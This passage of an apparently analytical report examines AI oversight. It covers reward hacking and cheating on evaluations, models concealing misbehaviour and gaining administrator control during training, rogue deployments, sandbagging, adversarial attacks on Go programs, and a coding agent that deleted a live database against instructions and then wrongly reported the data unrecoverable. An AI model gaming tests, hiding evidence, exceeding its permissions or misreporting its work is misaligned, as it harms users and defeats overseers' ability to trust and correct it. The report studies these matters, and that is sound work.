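The most serious objection to keeping an AI ignorant of people is that it may do exactly what it is told, with terrible results, like the golem that Morris and colleagues warn about. A hospital manager who asks an AI to shorten the waiting list does not want it to delete half the names. People leave most such conditions unstated because another person would take them for granted, but an AI that understands people poorly may fail to infer them.

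Kumar and Garrabrant accept much of it. They note that precise statements of a goal usually leave out something people care about, and that nobody knows how to turn vague requests into precise ones automatically without modelling people. They also doubt that a system could be completely ignorant of people, since even an abstract puzzle contains some information about whoever set it. Even if a system solved purely technical problems very well, people would still have to work out how to use the solutions to make the world better.

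Rogero describes models that learned to identify pneumonia from chest scans partly by recognising which hospital a scan came from, because some hospitals had more cases. The models did much worse on unfamiliar scans. Nothing in their training indicated that doctors wanted a diagnosis based on the patient's lungs.

A system can also know what people want and do something else. This may look like a misunderstanding from outside, but it needs a different remedy. A better understanding of people would help a system that had misunderstood its instructions. It might make matters worse if the system had understood its instructions and ignored them, because knowing more about people would help it hide what it had done.

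### Models that game their tasks

Task gaming, which researchers usually call reward hacking, means getting a high score in a way the person who set the task did not intend. Early cases involved no understanding of people. In a simulated boat race, for instance, a program circled endlessly to collect bonus items instead of finishing. According to Rogero, METR found that task gaming was increasingly evident in leading models in the first half of 2025, and it has become more elaborate since.

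In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. Cheating meant exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task ruled out (METR, 2026). In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it had to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

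The model cheated so often that METR could not reliably measure its ability. METR was trying to estimate the length of task the model could complete in half its attempts, measured by how long the task would take a human. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Excluding the cheating attempts gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an uncertainty range of 13 to 11,400 hours.

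None of this proves that the model knew it was doing something unwanted. When NIST, the US standards agency, looks for cheating, it doesn't consider what the model understood, because an unintended solution makes a test less informative either way. Some apparent cheating may be innocent. For example, a programmer at work might look up a known solution instead of working one out, and see nothing wrong with it. In another study cited by Rogero, an AI auditor examined 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 to fix software problems and judged that the model had done this in 63 per cent of the successful ones.

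Attempts to hide behaviour are better evidence, since a model has little reason to hide something it expects people to welcome. OpenAI told METR about incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Rogero adds that some models cheat after explicit instructions not to, and mention those instructions in their written reasoning as they do it. In notes written during training, one OpenAI model considered skipping the work a test was meant to check and concluded, "Let's hack." These cases are hard to explain as misunderstandings of what people wanted.

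Other cases are less clear. In one benchmark, the model's reasoning explicitly justified the exploit in 72 per cent of gaming episodes, and the benchmark's author thinks models often present an exploit as legitimate problem-solving. These justifications could be excuses or sincere mistakes about what the task allows. METR suspects that the wording of instructions affects how often models cheat, which would make sense if some models were unsure of the rules.

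METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects 44 cases from 2026 in which an agent took steps that were clearly against its user's intention. In 25, the agent both exceeded its task and tried to hide something. In five, its efforts could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. The collection can't show how common such behaviour is, because METR chose the most interesting cases from its own tests and took most of the others from companies' public reports, which may leave out worse ones.

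#### Whose wishes does a model follow?

A better way to separate knowledge from behaviour is to change what a model believes and watch what it does. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the same model, each on its own set of invented documents. Both sets described what two authorities wanted, such as the user and the grader that scores the model's work, and differed only in giving the grader opposite preferences. Both copies then did the same task. If their behaviour differed in the direction of the grader's supposed wishes, the model was acting on its beliefs about the grader, even if it never mentioned them.

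The researchers applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its training. These versions often followed the grader's wishes over those of users or developers, and Rogero reports that the tendency grew as training went on. This is direct evidence that a model can learn what its users want and still act on something else. However, the versions came from a capabilities-focused training run without safety training, so the result may not hold for the o3 that OpenAI released.

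If cheating earns a high score, reinforcement learning strengthens it, so a model that understands both its users and its grader will still learn to please the grader wherever the two conflict. Rogero describes a large-scale example at OpenAI, where models in training exploited an internal software system for more than two months, first to pass messages and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed. After it fixed the weaknesses and continued training, the models found another way to communicate through the system within days.

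If misunderstanding were the main cause of task gaming, gaming should become rarer as models get better at interpreting requests. The evidence is mixed. Rogero cites one study in which more capable models gamed their tasks more, except for GPT models, and another in which the exception was Claude models. In a third, more capable models gamed less. These studies compare overall capability, though, and a model could get better at coding without understanding its users any better.

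The problem also occurs outside tests. The research organisation Transluce examined records of people using coding agents and found high rates of agents exaggerating their success or weakening the processes meant to check them. It classed nearly 2 per cent of the sessions as severe.

#### Using a model's understanding to control it

Understanding people can also make a model easier to correct. Anthropic found that models that learned to game their tasks became more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. One of the more successful remedies is "inoculation prompting", in which developers tell a model during training that gaming the task is acceptable. A model rewarded for something it has permission to do is less likely to learn that it should defy people. This works only if the model understands the difference between permission and prohibition, which a behaviorist genie might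 not. But Rogero notes that researchers don't fully understand why the method works and that it has known gaps.

It is also harder to tell whether a remedy has worked when an AI understands people well. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because OpenAI's monitoring caught the misbehaviour and would probably have caught something worse. METR would be more worried if a future model misbehaved much less, since the model might have learned to avoid detection. Good conduct, like a good-looking transit design, is weaker evidence from a system that knows what its reviewers look for. METR adds that an outside test before release can't settle the matter, because that would take deep access to a company's internal systems.

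METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* separately assesses the means, motive and opportunity of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concludes that the agents plausibly had all three needed to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but did not have the means to make one very hard to shut down. A poorer understanding of people would have made the agents less able to hide such a deployment, but would not have removed any motive to start one.

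## Can people predict where an AI with a non-human profile will fail?

A model that tends to hide its misbehaviour is hard to predict, but even a model without that tendency can surprise people, because they judge its abilities by rules that work for humans. If a colleague can do a hard task, we assume she can do an easier one, and we are usually right. That assumption can fail badly for an AI with a very uneven profile, often on tasks that nobody thought to check.

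### From the hard task to the easy one

If two abilities correlate at 0.6 among people, the best guess at someone's score in the second is 0.6 times their score in the first, with both measured in human standard deviations. In Morris and colleagues' worked example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 in mathematics, which gives a predicted visual reasoning score of 0.6 × 1.99 = 1.19. Its actual score was −1.02, about 2.2 standard deviations lower.

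People's scores also differ from the prediction, but rarely by as much as Gemini's. At a correlation of 0.6, the standard deviation of their scores around the prediction is √(1 − 0.6²), or 0.8. Only about 3 in 1,000 people with Gemini's mathematics score would do as badly as Gemini did in visual reasoning.

The correlation of 0.6 is an assumption and is probably too high, since mathematics mostly correlates with other abilities at 0.25 to 0.50. With a correlation of 0.3, the predicted score falls to 0.60, and between 4 and 5 people in 100 would do as badly. The two tests also use different comparison groups, so the calculation gives only a rough idea of how wrong the guess can be. For Gemini 3 Pro, the rule with a correlation of 0.6 predicts a score of 1.37, and the actual score was 0.47. About 13 in 100 people with its mathematics score would do that badly, so on these two tests the newer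 model is much closer to what people would expect.

### How people generalise from a model's answers

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measured this kind of guess directly. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 judgements about questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law and chemistry to puzzles designed to be difficult for language models. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the model's answer to one didn't change people's expectations about the other, so the researchers used a small language model, BERT, to find pairs where it would.

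A wrong answer changed people's expectations more often than a right one. BERT's average predicted chance of a revised estimate was 46 per cent after a wrong answer and 32 per cent after a right one. In one example, a correct answer to a simple question about colour would do little to raise expectations for a difficult chemistry question, but a mistake would probably lower them. This habit could lead overseers to underestimate a system's dangerous abilities. Someone who watches a system miscount a stack of boxes may conclude that it could never break into a computer network, although hacking doesn't require that skill.

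The opposite mistake is to trust a system too much, which can make a better model less useful than a worse one. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can only do arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. Suppose there are 100 questions of each of the three types. Users of the first model learn its limits, give it only the arithmetic questions and get 100 correct answers. Users of the second see it solve multivariable calculus, give it all 300 questions and get 100 wrong answers.

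The researchers then used BERT's estimates of people's expectations to see how well they matched the answers of eight real models. The result depends on the stakes. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one costs α, using the model pays only when the chance of a right answer is at least:

α / (1 + α)

The threshold is 50 per cent when right and wrong answers matter equally (α = 1), and 99 per cent when a wrong answer matters 99 times as much as a right one. The table shows how well people's expectations matched three of the models, on a scale from 0 to 1.

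| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 matched people's expectations best of all eight models when stakes were low and worst when they were highest. But the scores in the last column are very close and come from 500 sampled pairs of questions, so I wouldn't rely on the exact ranking. A safer conclusion is that GPT-4's much greater ability didn't make its mistakes noticeably easier to predict when they mattered most.

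Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues looked for a safe zone in *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Nature, 2024), meaning a level of difficulty so low that a model either made no mistakes or made only mistakes that people would catch. Questions that were easy for people were generally easier for the models too, so judging difficulty by human standards works on average. But the larger, more heavily trained models still had no safe zone.

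These models were also less likely to avoid a question. They tended to give plausible wrong answers instead, as the data scientist Andreas Kaltenbrunner explained to Science Media Centre Spain. Avoidance is useful because it shows people where a model's abilities end. Suppose one model declines 30 questions out of 100 and gets 63 of the other 70 right, while another answers all 100 and gets 75 right. The second gives more correct answers, but 25% of its answers are wrong, compared with 10% of the first model's. Wout Schellaert, one of the researchers, doubts that users can make up for this by checking. He says in AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* that people rely too much on models and fail to recognise wrong results at different levels of difficulty.

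A 2023 field experiment showed how such reliance can lead to mistakes at work. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave some of 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group access to GPT-4. On 18 tasks that suited the model, those consultants got more done, worked faster and produced better work than colleagues without it. But on a business problem that the researchers had chosen to be just beyond GPT-4's abilities, consultants with the model were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it. Morris and colleagues summarise the study as showing that how hard a task seemed to people didn't indicate whether AI could do it.

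### Are newer models easier to predict?

All three studies tested models that are now several generations old. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later posted dozens of examples of similar problems in newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But they describe these examples as anecdotal, and those models are also from 2024. Some surprising gaps have lasted, though. In 2026, leading models that excel at mathematics still scored close to chance when asked to count the objects in a picture.

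There are some signs that AI errors on text have become more orderly. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, which describes a method for predicting AI performance, reports that the same model can score above 90 per cent on less demanding reasoning tests and below 15 per cent on more demanding ones. Models trained to reason at length, such as o1 and GPT-5, do better than standard models at logic and at working out what a user wants, but they also get worse as tasks become more demanding. Someone who knew how demanding a task was, as measured by its requirements rather than by how hard it feels, could therefore make a reasonable guess at the result.

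The AI newsletter post *The Smarter AI Gets, the Less You Can Trust It* describes research in which larger models became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones. This account is second-hand, so it is weak evidence. If the pattern holds, capable models should surprise people less often by failing at trivial tasks, but more of their unpredictable errors will occur in work that few people can check.

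The experiments on people need repeating with current models, because both the models and their users have changed. Vafa and colleagues expected people's guesses to shift as they learned more about language models, and hundreds of millions of people have since had years of practice. That practice may help less than it seems, because a user who learned in 2024 that models were bad at a task may be wrong about it by 2026.

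### A superhuman Go player with a blind spot

Experts can use a system for years without discovering some of its weaknesses. In the board game Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, capture stones by surrounding them and try to control more of the board. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself and is far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs to beat it.

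The researchers kept KataGo fixed while an attacking program played it repeatedly. The attacker could see how KataGo's neural network responded to any position but couldn't inspect the network's inner workings. The first attacker won 99.9 per cent of its games against a version of KataGo that didn't look ahead, by tricking it into ending the game too early. After the researchers blocked this trick with a hand-written rule, the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

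The researchers trained a second attacker against the repaired version of KataGo. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. It won 97 per cent of its games against KataGo set to play well above the level of the best human players. When KataGo examined ten million positions before each move, which can take over an hour even on a powerful home computer, the attacker still won 72 per cent of 50 games. KataGo's estimate of its chances gave no useful warning, because it was typically above 99 per cent for most of the game and often collapsed only one move before the ring was captured.

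The attacker is a program that loses to amateurs, yet it can beat KataGo, which can beat the world's best professionals. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the attack by studying the attacker's games. Playing online without a computer's help, he beat a top-ranked KataGo program in more than 90 per cent of games, and he also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. Go players had used KataGo for practice and analysis since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited this weakness before.

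KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with such rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after more training it won 47 per cent of its games against a repaired version. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested later versions of this repair and two other defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). In one, KataGo and an attacker trained against each other for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, a different design for processing images. Newly trained attackers beat all three defences.

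| Repair | Attack | Positions KataGo examined per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice with rings, December 2023 version | Tricking KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice with rings, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring with a very small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Long ring, by an attacker not used in the nine rounds | 512 | 81% |
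| Vision transformer | Ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs made attacks harder. The attacker with the long ring won only 4 per cent of its games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. But training that attacker took less than 5 per cent of the computing power used to train its opponent. Four of the five attacks in the table use the same basic trick. Human players see little difference between these rings and can easily learn to defend against them, but what KataGo learned from one kind of ring did not carry over reliably to the next.

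Tseng and colleagues point out that such weaknesses should be relatively easy to remove in Go, because the rules allow only certain moves, every game has an opponent trying to win, and KataGo is already far better than people. They expect more open-ended uses of AI to be harder to secure. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable, but other kinds of AI, including language models, also fail badly on inputs designed to trick them.

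### Can people use a blind spot to keep control?

A weakness in a powerful system might give people a way to stop it. If KataGo's makers needed to beat it, for example, they could use a trick that a person can learn. Developers can also keep a fixed copy of a system and attack it as often as they like, as Wang and colleagues did, which is an advantage the system doesn't have against them.

People can use the weakness only once they have found it, though. The second attacker took about 14 per cent as much computing power to train as KataGo, and it could lose thousands of games during training. People who discovered an AI escaping would have no time for this, so they would need to have found the weakness beforehand. They would also have to create the situation that triggers it. A Go player can steer a game towards a ring because the opponent must respond on the same board, but an AI that has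 copied itself to distant computers need not respond to what people do.

Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a known attack takes little effort compared with finding a new one. An attack might therefore stop working soon after people use it in public, especially if the system can retrain itself. Keeping the weakness secret would preserve it for an emergency but leave the system open to anyone else who found it. Criminals, for example, could use it to make a company's AI approve payments or hand over data.

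For these reasons, I think blind spots give people only a little extra control over a hostile system, while making every system less reliable. They may be most useful for control as a reason for caution. KataGo predicted an almost certain win just before it lost, so overseers shouldn't let a system act without limits just because its confidence is high or its average record is excellent.

### The Golem Problem

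A system can also cause serious harm when nobody is attacking it. Morris and colleagues describe one such case, the Golem Problem, in which a system has great skill but no common sense. Greater skill makes the problem worse because the system can do more damage before anyone intervenes, and because people who have seen its strengths may assume it also has ordinary judgement.

An accident in July 2025 shows part of the problem. The software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from Replit. According to his public account, he had told the agent to make no further changes without permission, but it deleted the project's live database, which contained records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data.

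The agent could write a working application within days, which most people can't do. Yet a novice programmer would probably have known not to touch a live database, especially after being told to change nothing. The case is an imperfect example of a golem, because a golem follows its orders too literally and this agent broke them. Its mistake was more a failure to keep following a stated rule as it worked than a failure to guess an unstated wish.

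Replit responded by separating the databases used for development from live ones. With this kind of protection, people have to decide in advance what a system must not be able to reach, and they don't have to predict its mistakes. But an agent that can't touch live data can't repair it either. Giving an agent more access so that it can do more makes it more important to know when it will fail.

Morris and colleagues suggest showing users a model's profile of strengths and weaknesses, and designing models to warn people about tasks they are weak at or recommend a more suitable model. They concede that this information may simply confuse people. To give a warning, a model must also detect its own weakness, and KataGo's estimates did not reveal its weakness.

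### Predicting failure from measured abilities

People might predict an AI's failures better if they used measurements instead of guesses. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the social sciences and understanding other minds. A score of 0 means the question doesn't need that ability, and the highest category is 5 or more. A language model assigned the scores, following instructions the researchers wrote.

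They measured the abilities of 15 language models on the same scales. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions that demand no more than that level on any other scale. Suppose a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail because its ability on the second scale is 2 and the question demands 4. Its ability of 4 on the third scale doesn't help. Comparing ability with demand on each scale avoids the human mistake of judging all of a system's abilities by one impressive one.

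The predictions come from a statistical program that learns which combinations of demands each model can handle and accounts for how easy each question is to guess. Its performance is measured by AUROC. If you pick at random one question that the model got right and one that it got wrong, the AUROC is the chance that the program gave the first a higher probability of success. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect program scores 1.

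| Model | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, weighted towards better models | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.71 |

The researchers tested the method on "new tasks" by leaving whole tasks out of the program's training data, and on "new benchmarks" by leaving out entire collections of tests. The method beat a language model trained to predict success from the text of the questions, which scored 0.79 on new tasks and 0.69 on new benchmarks. Microsoft, whose researchers helped develop the method, says it predicts performance on new tasks with about 88 per cent "accuracy" for models such as GPT-4o. In the 2025 paper, however, 0.88 is GPT-4o's AUROC on familiar tasks, not the share of predictions that were right. The difference matters because o1 answered 84 per cent of all the questions correctly, so a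 program that always predicted success for o1 would be 84 per cent accurate without identifying a single failure.

The drop on new benchmarks was largest for models that reason at length, including o1. The predicted probabilities for o1 still differed from its actual success rates by only about 1.5 percentage points on average. The program could therefore estimate quite well how many questions o1 would get wrong, but it was much worse at predicting which ones. Such an estimate may be enough for a company deciding whether a model's error rate is acceptable, but not for a doctor deciding whether to trust one answer.

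Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues think the main cause is a shortage of varied and very difficult questions. They think adding more could make predictions for new benchmarks as good as those for familiar tasks, but they haven't shown this yet. Their tests also leave out images and robots and include few tasks in which a system acts over many steps, so the method would have been little help in predicting the Replit accident. Only about 300 questions tested the understanding of other minds, the ability that matters most for manipulation.

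The method also assumes that a system will behave in use as it did under test. Its 18 scales measure abilities. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by one of the paper's authors, describes measuring propensities as a future extension. A model that games its tests will appear more capable than it is, so people will trust it with work it can't do. Hiding an ability is more dangerous for control. If a system deliberately failed the questions on hacking, its profile would show a weakness it doesn't have, and its overseers might give it network access because of that result.

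## Can people check reasoning that they could not have produced?

An overseer who can't predict when an AI system will fail can still check each piece of its work before anyone relies on it. People can do this even for some work they could never have produced. Checking works best in mathematics, where a simple program can check a proof that no human understands. It works much less well for plans and large bodies of code, because checking them takes human attention, and AI systems already write more than people can read.

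In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) say that catching an AI's errors depends on whether the errors are detectable and whether the overseer can spot them and respond effectively. They warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it, which creates only an illusion of control.

### Why checking can be easier than finding

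Suppose someone asks for two whole numbers, both greater than 1, that multiply to 8,633. The obvious method is to divide by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on through the prime numbers. The first 23 primes fail, and the 24th, 89, goes in exactly 97 times. But anyone given 89 and 97 can confirm the answer with one multiplication. They don't need to know how the person who found it did so, or whether that person is honest.

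The gap in difficulty between multiplying primes and recovering them from their product grows with the size of the primes. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in a tiny fraction of a second, but no publicly known method would let ordinary computers recover them from the product in any useful time. Much of the encryption on the internet relies on this.

Other claims have no quick check. The newsletter post *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) makes the general point that verifying is not always easier than generating. If a chess program claims that a move wins by force, a person has to follow every reply the opponent could make to check this. If the opponent has 30 possible replies each time, there are 27,000 variations to follow for a win that takes three replies and about 590 trillion for one that takes ten.

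Claims about safety are often hard to check because they cover every possible case. One crash is enough to show that a program has a bug, but showing that it never crashes means ruling out a crash on every possible input. A program that takes just two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, which is too many to test. A proof can cover them all in a limited number of steps.

### How a proof checker works

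Lean, the proof checker that appears most often in recent AI mathematics, is a formal language and a program. An author writes a statement and its proof in the language, and a small part of the program, the kernel, accepts each step only if it follows by fixed rules from definitions, axioms or earlier steps. For example, the kernel would reject a step claiming that 35 is even, but it accepts that 36 is even if earlier steps established that 6 is even, that 6² is 36 and that the square of every even number is even.

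A proof checker's result doesn't depend on whether a person or a hostile AI wrote the proof, or on how persuasive the writing is. People therefore have to trust the checker's kernel, which is small enough for experts to inspect, but they don't have to trust the AI. This makes a proof checker a good example of an independent audit.

Users still have to watch for loopholes. Lean's "sorry" keyword lets an author leave a step unproved, and authors can also add their own axioms. Someone who added the axiom that 0 equals 1 could prove anything. A proof counts as complete only if it contains no "sorry" and no extra axioms.

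The kernel also cannot check whether a statement matches what people meant. Suppose a company asks an AI for a program that sorts a list of names, along with a proof that it works. The AI states the requirement as "no name in the output comes before a name that should precede it" and supplies a program that always returns an empty list. An empty list has no names out of order, so the proof is correct, but the program is useless. The statement should also have required the output to contain the same names as the input.

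The assumptions of a proof may also be false. A proof that a program never sends data out of a computer may assume that the chip behaves as its manual describes. If the chip has a flaw, data could leak out even though every step of the proof is valid. Research papers can also exaggerate what a result means. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which presents a family of open language models, points out that formal checks will miss these exaggerations.

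### When the paper and the proof differ

Another problem is that when an AI writes both a mathematical paper and a Lean version of the same result, the two proofs may differ. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and published both a paper and a Lean proof. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two and found that the Lean proof does not follow the paper.

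One lemma in the paper states a bound that uses four more derivatives of a function than the result itself involves. The corresponding Lean code needs five, so it proves a weaker bound. Elsewhere, the paper and the Lean code give different bounds, with different arguments for them.

Bastounis and colleagues explain how this can happen with a much simpler example. They wrote a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the product equals −1 and the original expression equals 1. When a user asked ChatGPT to write that argument in Lean, it returned a proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it. An AI whose only target is a proof that Lean accepts has a reason to repair or replace a bad argument instead of translating it.

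In such cases Lean shows that the theorem is true, but the argument in the paper remains unchecked. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The mismatch matters more to a mathematician who builds on the paper's stronger bound, believing that a computer has checked it, than to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true.

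Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematics faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop, which no program can answer in every case. Their result is about all possible texts, so it means people can't count on a program to check that every paper matches its Lean version, but it doesn't prevent them from checking one particular paper.

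### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, organised into 372 families of related results. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reported that 127 of the 372 solved problems, or about a third, came with Lean code. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported the repository's own figure for Lean coverage, about 42 per cent of the main results. The difference may come from Lean proofs that OpenAI had promised to add, or from different counting rules.

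The share was higher among famous problems. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, surveyed 38 families chosen for the prominence of their problems and listed 19 as having a Lean version of the main result, but did not run the code. None of the manuscripts had passed peer review at the time.

OpenAI called the manuscripts "raw research data". According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, it also acknowledged that some results without Lean proofs could contain errors, and said it would keep earlier versions public when it made corrections. It had been more careful in August, when it released ten results. Each had a Lean proof, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI said it had helped prepare those manuscripts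 and took responsibility for their correctness.

Errors were found within a day of the October release. Retraction Watch's *'Give this paper a good review'*, a page of news summaries, reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair proofs or correct statements. None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof, according to thezvi. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the sign error, while Infobae credits outside experts.

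Three withdrawals out of 722 are weak evidence of how many manuscripts are wrong, because nobody could have read them all in a day. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most to prove correct or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that an AI checking tool found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on major problems, and that experts confirmed the mistakes. The main conclusions still held after revision, so many of the errors in such work may be repairable.

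Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems, and more than 3,600 of them did not lead to a published solution. If the model produced a convincing but wrong proof for 1 per cent of those, there would be about 36 false solutions to screen out, compared with the 372 families in the release. Lean would reject all of them, provided the formal statements were right, but without Lean people would have to find them by reading the proofs.

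That reading is slow. Xie notes that some of the manuscripts are 170 to 200 pages long. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 in his own field, number theory, and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. But Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, noticed that the manuscripts he looked at had better citations of other people's work.

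Later in October, OpenAI said that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. OpenAI has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it, so mathematicians elsewhere can't yet check it.

Human reviewers were already short of time. According to *K2-Horizon*, the main online archive for new papers in mathematics and physics received 53 per cent more submissions in 2025 than in 2022, and 30 per cent more in the first nine months of 2026 than in the same period a year earlier. Unlike referees, a proof checker can keep up with that growth, but only for results that someone has put into a formal language, and a person still has to read each formal statement.

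### Code that arrives faster than people can read it

Most software comes without a proof that it is correct. Developers test it on examples, and a colleague usually reads each proposed change, called a pull request, before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied what happened to this practice at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double completed pull requests per engineer within a year.

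The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. To estimate the effect of AI, they compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use it with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Average output rose from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests a month per active developer. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by about 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026, and that company-wide trends account for the rest of the rise. By then, the company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as written by AI.

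Total volume grew 3.1-fold over early 2025, but the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The company made up much of the difference with automated review.

| Share of pull requests with | At first | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated review | 19% | 84% |

The change was larger than these percentages show, because the total also grew. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 at the end. The number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, but the number that no human reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

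He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These are weak tests, as the researchers acknowledge, because they miss many defects, service failures and code that will be hard to maintain later. They are even weaker tests of control, because if an AI hid a back door in a working program, nobody would have reason to undo the change until someone discovered it.

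The company was also an unusually favourable setting for AI, with no limit on spending on the tools and many new projects, so other companies may see smaller gains and less strain on reviewers. The size of AI's effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using it. The decline in human review is easier to establish, since the researchers counted it directly.

### Plans and strategy

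Plans are harder to check than code because people can't run them in advance. An AI might recommend that a company enter a new market or that a government change its policy on a rival. An expert can check the plan's arithmetic and the facts it cites, but whether the plan will work depends on how other people react, which no one will know until the company or government has acted.

Judging the system by its record takes a long time. Suppose one adviser is right about yes-or-no decisions 60 per cent of the time and another only guesses. By the usual statistical standards, telling them apart reliably takes 150 to 200 independent decisions. At one decision a month, that is at least twelve years, and developers will have replaced the system long before then. A system with a good record could also be waiting for a more important decision before giving bad advice.

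People can make some plans easier to check by breaking them into smaller claims. They might test a new product in one town before selling it everywhere, or ask the AI to state in advance what would show that its plan was failing. This works when mistakes show up early and people can reverse them. It helps least when the parts of a plan all look harmless but cause damage together.

### Can people learn an AI's unfamiliar ideas?

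People could check more of an AI's work if they could learn the ideas behind it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried this with the game-playing program AlphaZero, which represents each chess position internally as a long list of numbers (*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, 2023). They searched those numbers for patterns that distinguished AlphaZero's preferred lines of play from weaker alternatives, and treated each pattern as a possible concept.

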